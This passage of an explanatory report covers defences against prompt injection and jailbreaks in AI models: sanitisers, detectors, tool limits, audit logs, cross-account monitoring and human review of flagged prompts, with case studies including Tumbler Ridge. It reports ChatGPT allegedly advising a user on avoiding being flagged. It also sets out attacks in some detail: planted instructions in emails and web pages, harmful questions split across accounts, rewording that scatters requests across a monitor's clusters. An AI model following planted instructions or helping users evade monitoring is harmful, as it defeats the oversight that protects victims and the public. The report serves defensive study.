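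These averages all come from a small model with 4 billion parameters, but larger models were vulnerable too. On one set of questions, without any of these defences, the plain fixed attack succeeded 70% of the time against GPT-5 and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Geng and colleagues also planted false information that contained no instructions, to make the model answer a question wrongly. This worked 81% of the time without a defence, 78% with DataFilter and 81% with PIGuard. A filter that looks for instructions finds none in such text, which is the difficulty OpenAI describes.

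### Newer sanitisers and detectors

Some newer sanitisers work without judging what a text means. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026) tests one that neutralises the parts of a web page that human readers cannot see, along with a program that strips out invisible characters. Honest authors have few reasons to hide text from people but not from software, so removing it should rarely do harm. When the testers revised their attacks, the attacks succeeded more often against every defence, but the ranking stayed the same, with combined defences best and having no defence worst. This supports cleaning web pages as a first step, though cleaning leaves any instructions in visible text untouched.

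The rule-based sanitiser in *SPILLWAY* (2026) removes text that imitates a system message, text that addresses the agent about its task, and any claim that a payee's bank details have changed. It applies these rules without calling a language model, so an attacker cannot use hidden text to persuade a model to skip them. But some of the rules match the exact wording that a standard test uses to present its attacks, so a good score on that test would be weak evidence that the sanitiser stops attacks worded differently. A strict rule about bank details will also sometimes remove genuine notices that a supplier has changed banks.

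*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks that imitate the boundaries between pieces of data, so that the agent confuses one piece with another. A sanitiser can remove the characters that mark these boundaries, but a model may treat many different characters as boundaries, and web addresses and file paths need some of them. In the paper's tests, removing such characters made attacks less successful but also made the agent much less useful.

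*AlignSentinel* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a detector, which missed only a slightly larger share of injections under an adaptive attack. That result may hold up, but DataFilter also looked strong against the adaptive attacks its developers wrote, so independent researchers need to confirm it with a different attack.

### What detectors are good for

Nasr and colleagues call detectors a useful but limited part of a defence, because detectors are fairly easy to install and can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

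An opportunistic attacker might plant the same text on many web pages and wait for assistants to read it. Going by the averages in *PIArena*, a text using well-known tricks would succeed against about 720 of every 1,000 unprotected assistants and 220 of every 1,000 protected by PIGuard. That is a large reduction, but an attacker who adapted to PIGuard would succeed against most of the protected assistants.

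How much this protection reduces an assistant's usefulness depends on the assistant's tasks. PIGuard lowered usefulness by two percentage points in Geng and colleagues' tests, which mostly involved documents, but by 35 points in Nasr and colleagues' office tasks. Emails and calendars are full of harmless instructions, so an assistant that handles them may lose much more usefulness to false alarms than one that answers questions about reports.

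Training also makes some models much harder to divert than others. Dziemian and colleagues ran a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are much lower than those of Nasr and colleagues, partly because the contest counted each attempt separately, while Nasr and colleagues counted goals that an attacker could pursue for hundreds of queries. In most scenarios, contestants also had to hide the attack from the user. But they could read the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker rarely can. No model resisted every attack, and successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, so contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

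### Limiting what the model can do

OpenAI says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). Developers can try to limit the damage from injections that get through.

Tool Filter, one of the defences that Wang and colleagues tested for comparison, makes the agent choose its tools before it reads any outside text. If the user asks for a summary of her emails, the agent might select only the tool for reading email. A planted message can still lead the model to try to delete a file, but the model has no tool for doing so.

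In AgentDojo, this reduced the success rate of the strongest fixed attack from 42.5% to 6.9%. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 81.4% to 68.0%, a drop of about one in six. Some tasks require a tool that can't be predicted from the request. If a user asks her assistant to do whatever her manager's latest email asks, the assistant can't determine which tools it needs until it has read the email.

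Against fixed attacks, DataFilter did better than Tool Filter on both counts. The argument for limiting tools is that an attacker can't bring back a tool the agent has given up by rewording the injection. Nasr and colleagues left Tool Filter and similar designs out of their tests because their attacks would have been guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that these designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. An attacker can also misuse the remaining tools. For example, an assistant asked to send an email has to keep its email tool, and a planted instruction could change the recipient.

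OpenAI applies a narrower limit in ChatGPT, called Safe Url. OpenAI compares the assistant to a customer service worker who will sometimes be deceived, so the employer caps the refunds one worker can give. Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks her to confirm, or blocks the transfer and tells the assistant to find another way. This leaves the assistant more freedom than Tool Filter does, but it interrupts the user and depends on her noticing that something is wrong. It also would not stop the hidden contract deadline attack, which sends no information to anyone.

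A developer can combine limits with a sanitiser. *SPILLWAY* does so because a model that has read an injection may keep following the attacker's instructions and neglect the user's task, even if the limits block every harmful action. Cleaning the text first makes the model more likely to complete the task.

### Whose account is in the log?

After an injection, the logged account usually belongs to the victim, so suspending it would not stop the attacker from using the same text on others. The log may also lack the failed attempts a jailbreaker leaves behind, because an attacker can refine a planted instruction on a private copy of an agent.

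A log therefore has to connect the flag to the document as well as to the account. Microsoft's audit records for its Copilot assistants do this. Each record names the user, the time and every file, email or other item that Copilot accessed for its answer. The records flag a suspected jailbreak on the user's message and a suspected injection on the specific item that Copilot read.

An investigator can use such a record to find the planted text, remove it and warn other people whose assistants opened the same file. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's guide for investigators recommends using the list of accessed items to work out how far an incident spread. The audit log does not contain the full prompts and answers, so investigators who need those must look for them with separate tools. Tracing the source of an injection can therefore require less of the victim's text than judging whether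 a user meant to jailbreak a chatbot. But it still requires a list of what the victim was reading, and file names alone can reveal an illness or a planned redundancy.

Victims may depend on these records because they have no other way of finding out. Dziemian and colleagues note that users tend to see only the agent's final reply, which can hide what the agent did. Many products also show a history of the agent's actions, but it is usually too long and complicated for a person to check. In the example of the contract deadline, the log would show that the assistant marked the message as read just after opening the planted email. It might not show who wrote that email, since the sender's address may be false. If the text came from a public web page, the company that hosts the page may have the only record of who put it there.

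## What can logs reveal that a filter cannot?

Someone trying to jailbreak a commercial chatbot usually has to practise on the chatbot itself, where the provider can record every failure, whereas someone who plants instructions in a web page can practise elsewhere first. Davies and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring queries for patterns to defend against their own automated attack.

To monitor patterns, a provider first has to work out which records belong together. The simplest way is to group them by account. The provider can also link accounts that share a payment card or a network address, or that send very similar prompts. These links can be wrong, since everyone in a student residence may share a network address.

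The provider's software then adds up the evidence in each group. One flag in a month means little, but two hundred in an hour, on prompts that differ by a few characters, suggest that a program is searching for a gap in the filter. To find near-copies, the software can convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings. It also checks for different requests that could be parts of one harmful project. Depending on the result, the provider can limit how fast the accounts send prompts, ban them or open an investigation.

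A prompt may become suspicious only when another arrives a week later, so the provider has to store prompts before it knows which ones will matter.

### How many accounts would an attack need?

The attack on Anthropic's filters took about 660,000 queries, sent from accounts that were exempt from bans. Suppose the filter flags half of the queries and the provider bans an account at its 100th flag. Both figures are invented. Each account then lasts for about 200 queries, and the attacker needs

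accounts = queries × share flagged / flags allowed per account = 660,000 × 0.5 / 100 = 3,300.

The queries cost $330. If a usable account costs $2, which is also an invented figure, the accounts cost 20 times as much. That ratio depends heavily on the threshold for a ban.

| Flags before a ban | Queries per account | Accounts needed | Cost at $2 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 33,000 | $66,000 |
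| 100 | 200 | 3,300 | $6,600 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 330 | $660 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 33 | $66 |

A filter's mistakes fall unevenly on its users, so a provider can't just choose the lowest threshold. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, a typical user who sends ten prompts a day gets about two flags a year. But if the filter flags 2% of a nurse's prompts because she often asks about overdoses, she reaches ten flags in 50 days at the same rate of use.

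The provider could let old flags expire to protect people like her, but a patient attacker can take advantage of that. If the limit is 100 flags a week, an attacker with 500 accounts can collect 99 flags on each of them every week without losing an account. The whole search would take just under seven weeks.

Shared accounts make the calculation less reliable too. If a business sends all its customers' prompts through one account without identifying each person, that account needs a higher threshold, so an attacker among the customers can send more suspicious prompts before reaching it. Stolen accounts help attackers because they come with a payment history and months of ordinary use, which make them look less suspicious than new ones. Banning a stolen account also hurts the victim.

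Links between accounts let the provider ban many at once. If the 3,300 accounts use only ten payment cards, and a ban covers every account on the same card, the attacker runs out of accounts after ten bans. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on ordinary accounts, so nobody knows how many accounts the attack would use up.

### Repeated queries to image classifiers

Researchers faced a similar problem with image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An attacker who sees only the label can alter a picture slightly, check the label and repeat this thousands of times until the program mislabels it. Each picture looks normal on its own, so the attack is visible only across the series. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed storing an encoded version of each user's queries and flagging users whose new pictures were too similar to their earlier ones. Later detectors compared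 compact fingerprints of the pictures.

In 2023, Feng and colleagues showed that attackers could adapt to these detectors. An attacker can first learn how similar two queries may be before the detector reacts, then make later queries less similar than that. The attacker learns this from the detector's decisions, much as a jailbreaker learns from a filter's refusals.

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites this research as a forerunner of its own tests of language models. Chatbots add a difficulty because an attacker can send a series of prompts that have little in common and are each harmless alone.

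### Harmful projects in harmless-looking pieces

In the 2025 tests, a weak model without safeguards split each forbidden question into smaller ones, put these to a stronger model and combined the answers. The test used 50 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. When asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3% right because it refused nearly all of them. The weak model alone did little better than guessing, but it got 50.6% right when it split the questions up and used the stronger model's answers.

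A filter that reads each small question separately has little evidence to judge it by. Brown and colleagues measured filter performance with the AUC, the chance that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Llama Guard scored 0.60 on the split questions, and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack.

The researchers then let the monitor use each user's history. Their first version read only the most recent queries, fewer than 100, so an attacker could evade it by sending harmless queries until it no longer read the earlier pieces of the attack. The second version kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from the user's whole history and had a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large version of Llama 3, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the retrained Llama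 Guard.

Filler still caused many more false positives with every classifier tested. Anyone who sends 400 prompts will probably have a few that look odd out of context, which makes it harder to tell a heavy user from an attacker who hides harmful prompts among filler. This kind of monitor needs to keep far less text than a full log, but it keeps the prompts that look worst for the user.

It also assumes that the attacker stays on one account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their attacking software split hacking exercises into parts, disguised them as routine engineering and gave each to a separate copy of GPT-5.2, as if through different accounts. At modest false positive rates, an ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that split the task within one conversation, but only about 20% of those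 spread across accounts.

The researchers' own monitor starts by giving each request a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and an embedding, e. It keeps clusters of similar requests, each with a centre c, and finds

nearest cluster = the one with the largest e · c.

A request joins a cluster if it is close enough to that cluster's centre. Otherwise it starts a new one. Comparing a request with a limited number of centres is much faster than comparing it with every stored conversation, so the monitor can work on live traffic. For each cluster, the monitor keeps a list of suspicious requests from any account, with duplicates removed. When the total of the highest scores on the list exceeds a set limit, a language model reads those requests together and decides whether to refuse the new one.

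Suppose the monitor's limit for the sum of the top three scores is 1.5, and three accounts send related requests that score 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. A filter that blocks at 0.9 would pass each request, but the scores add up to 1.6, so the monitor reviews them.

Brown and colleagues tested this in simulated traffic, counting an attack as caught if the monitor refused any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
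|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Monitoring across accounts helped, but a refusal rate of 1.47% would interrupt 14,700 of every million harmless conversations. A public chatbot would also have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and the researchers found that their monitor's advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. A provider could use the same signal to start an investigation instead of refusing the request, which would spare innocent users the interruption but give the attacker more time.

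Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They found that renaming files or describing the tasks in different words could scatter one project over several neighbouring clusters and delay the review. The researchers changed the monitor so it checked a set of related clusters instead of one.

In the exercise, the monitor also unexpectedly became better at catching ordinary jailbreaks as related attempts built up in other sessions, even when the attacker changed user IDs. People refining a jailbreak kept reusing variants of it. This supports David C's argument that failed attempts leave traces worth logging.

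A monitor may recognise an attack too late. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, built about 6,200 simulated records of AI agents at work. In one, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and a flag at message 71 would come after the theft.

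Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor set-ups. Those that judged the agent's actions separated harmful records from harmless ones very well, with an AUC of 0.95 for split requests and 0.99 for prompt injections. But on split requests, every set-up did poorly at raising its first flag after the agent first committed to harm and before the attack was complete. A late flag can still lead to a ban or a warning to the victim, but it cannot undo the theft of data.

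### When nothing links the accounts

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao et al., 2026) considers an attacker whose accounts have nothing visible in common. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a program. They may belong to one attacker who will combine the parts, or to three students who have never met. If the requests are the same in both cases, the provider's log is too, and no one can tell the cases apart by analyzing it.

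The provider can still stop the attacker by refusing one of the parts to everybody. Suppose innocent users send 100 requests for the first part, 40 for the second and 20 for the third. The cheapest choice is to refuse the third part, which stops the attack and turns away 20 innocent requests. The provider could instead decide at random whether to do this. If it turns away an average of B innocent requests, then

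attack success rate = 1 − B/20.

A provider willing to refuse 1% of these 160 innocent requests can turn away 1.6 on average, so the attacker succeeds 92% of the time. Better software cannot lower that rate as long as the attacker's requests look the same as everyone else's.

If the innocent users who ask for a part usually have long-standing accounts, the provider can refuse new accounts while turning away few of those users. Sun and colleagues calculate that an ideal monitor could then stop every attack on the first attempt while refusing about 0.8% of innocent requests for the same parts. But this protection weakens quickly if the attacker can try again from new accounts. In a related calculation, the attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each part and 92% with sixteen.

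They also tested ten actual policies, using 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same functions. Each policy was allowed to refuse at most 1% of those innocent requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. No policy reliably stopped the attacks within these limits. On types of task that were not in the defences' training, attackers succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

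One of the ten was adapted from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system with the same lead author, designed to link the pieces of an attack by meaning alone, without account data. In the *TwinGate* paper's own test, the system recognised more than 76% of malicious projects, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. In the later test, the adapted version blocked nothing at the threshold chosen to meet the limits. This was probably because the later test included innocent people asking for exactly what the attacker needed, so the meaning of a request no longer identified the attacker.

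The tasks and traffic in these tests were artificial, and nobody knows how often real attackers keep their accounts completely separate. Sun and colleagues conclude that, against those who do, the provider needs more than the text of the requests, such as reliable links between accounts or a real cost for each new one. The account arithmetic supports adding a cost, since doubling the price of an account doubles the cost of an attack that relies on new ones. Identity checks could both link accounts and make new ones more expensive, but they would shut out some legitimate users and require the provider to handle more personal information.

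### Retraining a filter on logged attacks

A provider that can't tell who sent an attack can still use its wording to improve the filter. AdaptiveGuard, the filter that Yang and colleagues built, does this automatically. It uses GPT-2, a small language model that computes a list of numbers, f, for each prompt. The filter measures how far this list is from the average for safe training prompts, and from the average for unsafe ones:

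d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)).

Here μ is the average, and Σ describes how much training prompts vary around it. If f were a single number with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, a prompt at 16 would have a distance of 3. The filter takes the smaller of the prompt's two distances. If that distance is larger than those of 99% of the training prompts, the filter treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it. Each update takes about 0.6 seconds and adjusts a small set of added parameters, leaving the original ones unchanged.

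Yang and colleagues tested this on ten types of jailbreak. For each type, they gave the filter one example at a time and checked it after each update on 50 other prompts of that type. The slowest type took 38 updates, compared with a median of two. The filter learned fixed templates quickly but took longer to learn encoded prompts and prompts in Zulu.

Training on new examples can make a model forget older ones, so the researchers also tested the filter on 954 plainly worded prompts, both safe and unsafe. Its F1 score on these stayed at about 85%, changing by at most 0.4 percentage points. When they retrained all of its parameters instead, the filter learned the new attacks just as well, but its F1 score on the plain prompts was only 80%.

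Every prompt used to update the filter in the test was a known jailbreak. Prompts in real logs aren't labeled, so the test left out the hardest part of learning from them, which is identifying the jailbreaks. The reported figures imply that the filter also marked about 3.5% of the plainly worded prompts as unfamiliar. If 1 prompt in 10,000 were a jailbreak, the filter would mark more than 300 other prompts for every jailbreak it found. Training it to treat all of these as attacks would teach it to block anything unusual, and an attacker could make this worse by deliberately sending odd but harmless prompts. A person or another program therefore has to sort the prompts before they are used for training.

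Retraining works best against attacks that people copy from each other, because one logged example can help block everyone else who uses the same template. It works less well against software that can search for a new attack, but each search produces more flags, so retraining and account bans can complement each other.

### Misuse that providers found in their records

Simulated traffic can't show whether monitoring catches real attackers, but providers have published some cases in which it did. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002. According to a summary by Brown and colleagues (2026), the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against thirty targets around the world. Software outside Claude split the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work, such as mapping a system or checking whether login details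 were valid. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

This is good evidence that logs can expose misuse that is hard to recognise in a single exchange. It also shows that even a capable group may leave enough in common between its sessions for a provider to connect them. Sun and colleagues' attacker never left such a connection.

The 2025 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a case from a provider's threat report in which people trying to get remote jobs under false identities used language models at each step of the application, from writing cover letters to answering interview questions. An honest applicant might make any one of those requests, so an investigator can detect the fraud only by comparing many of them.

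The same paper describes a man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had earlier asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. In hindsight, these questions help explain his preparations, but many people could have innocent reasons for asking about ammunition speed or fireworks laws.

Threat reports include only the campaigns that a provider found and chose to publish, so readers can't tell from them how many it missed. A provider could estimate the share it misses by having testers run realistic attacks from ordinary accounts, without warning its monitoring staff, and counting how many the staff catch.

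The reports also can't show whether a ban stopped the people behind an account. They may have opened new accounts, moved to another company's chatbot or downloaded an open model. If they left, the first company's records would look the same as if they had given up. Counts of banned accounts also don't show how many people were behind them. About 440 attackers like the one in the example, with 3,300 accounts each, could use as many accounts as the 1.45 million that Anthropic banned in half a year.

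## What does human review of flagged prompts add?

Pattern monitoring flags suspicious accounts, but a novelist's or a nurse's account can look as suspicious as a criminal's. Providers therefore have people read some of the records before deciding whether to ban a user or call the police. Reviewers can rarely stop a harmful answer, because a careful reading takes minutes and the chatbot answers in seconds. They mostly decide what happens to the account afterwards, and their verdicts help the provider find out how often its filters are wrong.

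### From a flag to a decision

OpenAI described its review process in April 2026. Its flags come from classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files. Reviewers work in secure systems, under confidentiality rules and with limited access to information about the user. If they find an offence that merits a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account at once, and it may also ban the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. A few cases that suggest serious real-world harm are investigated further and rated for risk against set criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on the difficult ones.

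Banned users can appeal to OpenAI. The company does not mention notifying users when a reviewer reads their conversations and dismisses the flag, so they may never find out.

Anthropic's process appears to be similar. According to an arrest report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office*, Anthropic monitors chats for key phrases and threatening content and sends the more severe cases to a person. Anthropic's privacy policy of September 2026 allows it to disclose information to prevent serious harm to people or property. Its report on government requests defines emergencies more narrowly, as involving danger of death or serious physical injury. OpenAI's standard for calling the police is an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Anthropic's privacy policy would therefore allow it to report a plan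 to burn down an empty building, which might not meet OpenAI's standard, but a policy on what a company may disclose is weak evidence of what its reviewers actually report.

People also read prompts for reasons unrelated to misuse. According to Business Today's *Florida woman used Claude as a 'diary'*, contractors for Microsoft can see the prompts, uploaded photos and results from Copilot's image editor. Some of the material was sexual, disturbing or potentially illegal, but their job was to judge whether the edits were accurate, not to flag misuse. Reviews like these expose users' text and pictures to another person but do little to catch attackers.

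### What people judge better than software

A human reviewer can read a flagged prompt alongside earlier messages, which a filter that scores a single exchange doesn't take into account. One respondent in Grosse and Ebert's survey, for example, wanted a gory scene for a book. A reviewer who scrolled back from such a request might find forty pages of manuscript. Similarly, a nurse's question about a lethal dose looks less suspicious after a week of questions about ward rotas.

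Victims and offenders can also use the same words. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses child sexual abuse. A filter that recognises only the topic could flag a person describing abuse they suffered, and a human reader would usually notice the mistake.

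People are probably most useful against jailbreaks when they review whole accounts. In the invented example of an automated search, the filter flagged 330,000 prompts. A reviewer would need to read only a few dozen near-copies to see their purpose.

But reviewers have only the text, and they usually can't ask the user a question or check a claim to work in a hospital. A jailbreaker can write a convincing manuscript, and a reviewer may be no better than a chatbot at recognising a request disguised as a story. In technical fields, a reviewer without the right training may not be able to tell a textbook explanation from dangerous help.

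Reviewers and investigators need to see the chatbot's answers as well as the user's prompts. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to murder his young son and attack the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The farmer spent 54 days in custody before being conditionally released. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his prompts but not ChatGPT's answers. If so, investigators would have had trouble telling which statements he volunteered and which the chatbot drew out of him.

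### How many reviewers would it take?

In an earlier invented example, a chatbot received 100 million prompts a day, and its filter flagged 9,500 attacks and 49,995 harmless prompts. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each flag and reads for six hours a day, then

reviewers on duty = flags × minutes per flag / minutes worked = 59,495 × 5 / 360 ≈ 826.

Since the chatbot runs all week and each reviewer works five days, the company would need about 1,160 reviewers, before allowing for holidays and illness. At one minute per flag, only 165 people would be needed on duty, but they would have little time to read the surrounding conversation, which is the main reason for using people.

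Suppose the company has 50 reviewers on duty. They can read 3,600 flags a day, or 6% of the total. If they choose flags at random, they will find about 575 attacks and read about 3,025 harmless prompts, along with the conversations around them. If software ranks the flags well enough that half of the top 3,600 are attacks, the reviewers will find 1,800 attacks and read 1,800 harmless prompts.

The company can't use those top-ranked cases to estimate how often its flags are correct, because they are the ones most likely to be correct. For that estimate, reviewers would have to spend some of their time on flags chosen at random. If 16% of 400 random flags prove correct, the share among all flags is probably between about 12% and 20%.

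Random sampling is much less useful for finding attacks that the filter missed. In this example, nearly 100 million unflagged prompts include 500 attacks. If the reviewers spent a day reading 3,600 of those prompts, they would have about a 2% chance of finding even one attack. The company would learn more from test attacks, and nobody would have to read thousands of innocent conversations.

Better software can reduce the workload. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, published in November 2026, OpenAI announced a new classifier for images of child sexual abuse. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's early internal tests suggested that it could cut the number of images needing review by 48% while finding about as many abusive ones. The same cut in the invented example would leave about 31,000 flags a day and require about 430 reviewers on duty. But the gain may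 be smaller for text, because reviewers can often judge an image by looking at it, while they may have to read several earlier messages to make sense of a suspected jailbreak.

### How often are reviewers right?

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 child-safety reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency requests from governments. It gives no figures for reviewers, appeals or referrals OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative.

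The European Union's Digital Services Act requires providers to report on complaints and on the people who moderate content. OpenAI publishes its data in separate spreadsheets, and its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* helps to interpret them. The company counts warnings as suspensions, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. Dividing successful complaints by suspensions would therefore not give the share of suspensions that were mistaken.

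Appeals are a weak measure of accuracy. Anthropic reversed about 3% of the appeals it received in the second half of 2025, but it received only about 3.6 appeals for every 100 bans. Some innocent users probably didn't appeal, and some attackers may have opened new accounts instead. A provider that hears appeals against its own decisions may also repeat its mistakes.

A better test would have two people judge the same cases independently. Even then, a high rate of agreement can mislead, because most cases may be obviously harmless. Suppose each reviewer finds a violation in 10% of cases and the two agree 90% of the time. If they had decided at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

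κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44.

Here the reviewers' agreement was better than chance, but by less than half of the possible margin. Even if they agreed perfectly, they could both be wrong, for example because they follow the same bad rule.

OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to including bans or referrals by country, and has promised only findings it considers meaningful. Without data on outcomes, such as how many referrals led to a conviction, a large number of referrals could reflect either good detection or a low threshold for referral.

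### Tumbler Ridge

Little is public about how reviewers handle jailbreak attempts. Two cases from 2026 provide some evidence about human review in general, although both concern threats of violence.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and then killed herself. OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, anonymous sources told the Wall Street Journal that she had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. They said about a dozen employees debated the case and some urged the company's leaders to alert the police.

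OpenAI says it considered contacting the Canadian police before the school shooting but did not find credible or imminent planning. A police spokesman confirmed in Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT was aware of Canadian school shooter's suspicious activities* that the company contacted them only after the shooting.

OpenAI later acknowledged that she had got around the ban by using a second account, according to Western Standard's *Tumbler Ridge shooter allegedly used ChatGPT to alter gun parts*. The magazine Mother Jones, which says it obtained her chats, reported that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026). If that is true, the reviewers' decision to ban her was sound but did little good, because the company failed to enforce it.

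OpenAI's staff also had only part of the evidence. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that the game platform Roblox had banned her too, and that posts attributed to her on a website about gore and death described an addiction to violent content. The police had records of contact with her over her mental health. A report from OpenAI in 2025 might have let the police connect some of this evidence. Nobody knows whether they would have done so or could have prevented the attack, which was still eight months away.

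Survivors, witnesses and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI for negligence. The province has complained that the company would not give it the shooter's conversations (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). On 3 December a California judge ordered OpenAI's chat logs in the case made public with limited redactions (CityNews, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Outsiders may soon be able to judge the 2025 decision, but to do so fairly they will have to separate what the shooter wrote before the ban from what she wrote afterwards, which the reviewers could not have known.

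### The diary in Florida

In the Florida case, a woman in Lee County allegedly wrote to Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day, according to Tom's Hardware, she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the threat, and a human reviewer judged it credible and reported it to the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and court records list a felony charge dated 30 September.

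She told investigators she used Claude as a kind of diary and reportedly denied intending an attack, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Kobieta z Florydy usłyszała zarzuty po rozmowie z chatbotem*. The court scheduled her arraignment, where a defendant answers the charge, for 2 November. The charge does not prove that the reviewer was right about the danger.

Florida's law applies to threats that someone sends, posts or transmits in a way that lets another person view them. A defence lawyer could argue that a private conversation with software does not qualify. A prosecutor could reply that Anthropic's staff could read it. If a court accepted that reply, the existence of human review would help make a threat typed in private a crime. In an earlier case, OpenAI reported a man who had talked about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including one under the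 same law, so his case probably did not settle the question.

Other referrals have had different results. In August, Anthropic told the police about a user who threatened its chief executive and said he had bought a rifle, but the police did not arrest him.

### Do companies report too little or too much?

Critics of under-reporting point to Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI considered the account dangerous enough to ban and some of its staff reportedly wanted to call the police. Niki Sharma, then British Columbia's departing attorney general, said in November that "big tech has been left to regulate itself" for too long. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police, according to Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*.

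OpenAI originally replied in February that reporting too readily can also do harm. It said an unannounced police visit can be distressing and that referrals raise privacy concerns. The objection is serious because many people who write about violence are angry, ill or inventing a story, and a visit from armed officers can go badly. Users who fear a report may also stop describing violent thoughts to a chatbot that might have persuaded them to seek help.

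OpenAI has since described a more flexible standard, under which its reviewers can refer a case even if the user never states the target, method and time of an attack. The company has not made clear whether reviewers already had this freedom in June 2025. *Southport Inquiry*, a summary of a British public inquiry by the news aggregator HeadTopics, reports that OpenAI's Brian Fishman defended the original decision there but said the referral process had improved.

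OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026, a little over two a day. It says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but does not compare the total with earlier quarters or report the number of arrests.

Some mistakes are unavoidable because attackers are so rare. Suppose reviewers examine a million flagged conversations about violence in a year, and 100 of the people who wrote them would attack someone. Under a lenient standard, reviewers report 90 of the attackers and 1% of everyone else, or about 10,000 people. Under a strict standard, they report 40 attackers and 0.01% of everyone else, or about 100 people. Moving from the strict standard to the lenient one catches 50 more attackers but adds about 9,900 mistaken reports. These figures are invented, and providers have not published the ones needed to replace them.

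Lawsuits could push companies towards the lenient standard. A family can sue over an attack that a company failed to report, while someone harmed by a mistaken report may find it harder to prove what the reviewer should have known. Florida has also sued OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

Companies can alert people other than the police. In some cases OpenAI notifies parents who have linked their account to their child's, and in April it announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted person whom it can notify when the user may need support. These measures could bring help sooner and without armed officers, but someone has to set them up in advance, and a person planning an attack has good reason not to.

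## How long are prompts kept, and what does the law require?

A California judge could order the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chats made public in December 2026 only because a copy still existed about 18 months after OpenAI banned her account. How long a company keeps a chat depends on the product, the user's settings, whether a filter flagged the chat and sometimes a lawsuit that doesn't involve the user.

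### What providers promise

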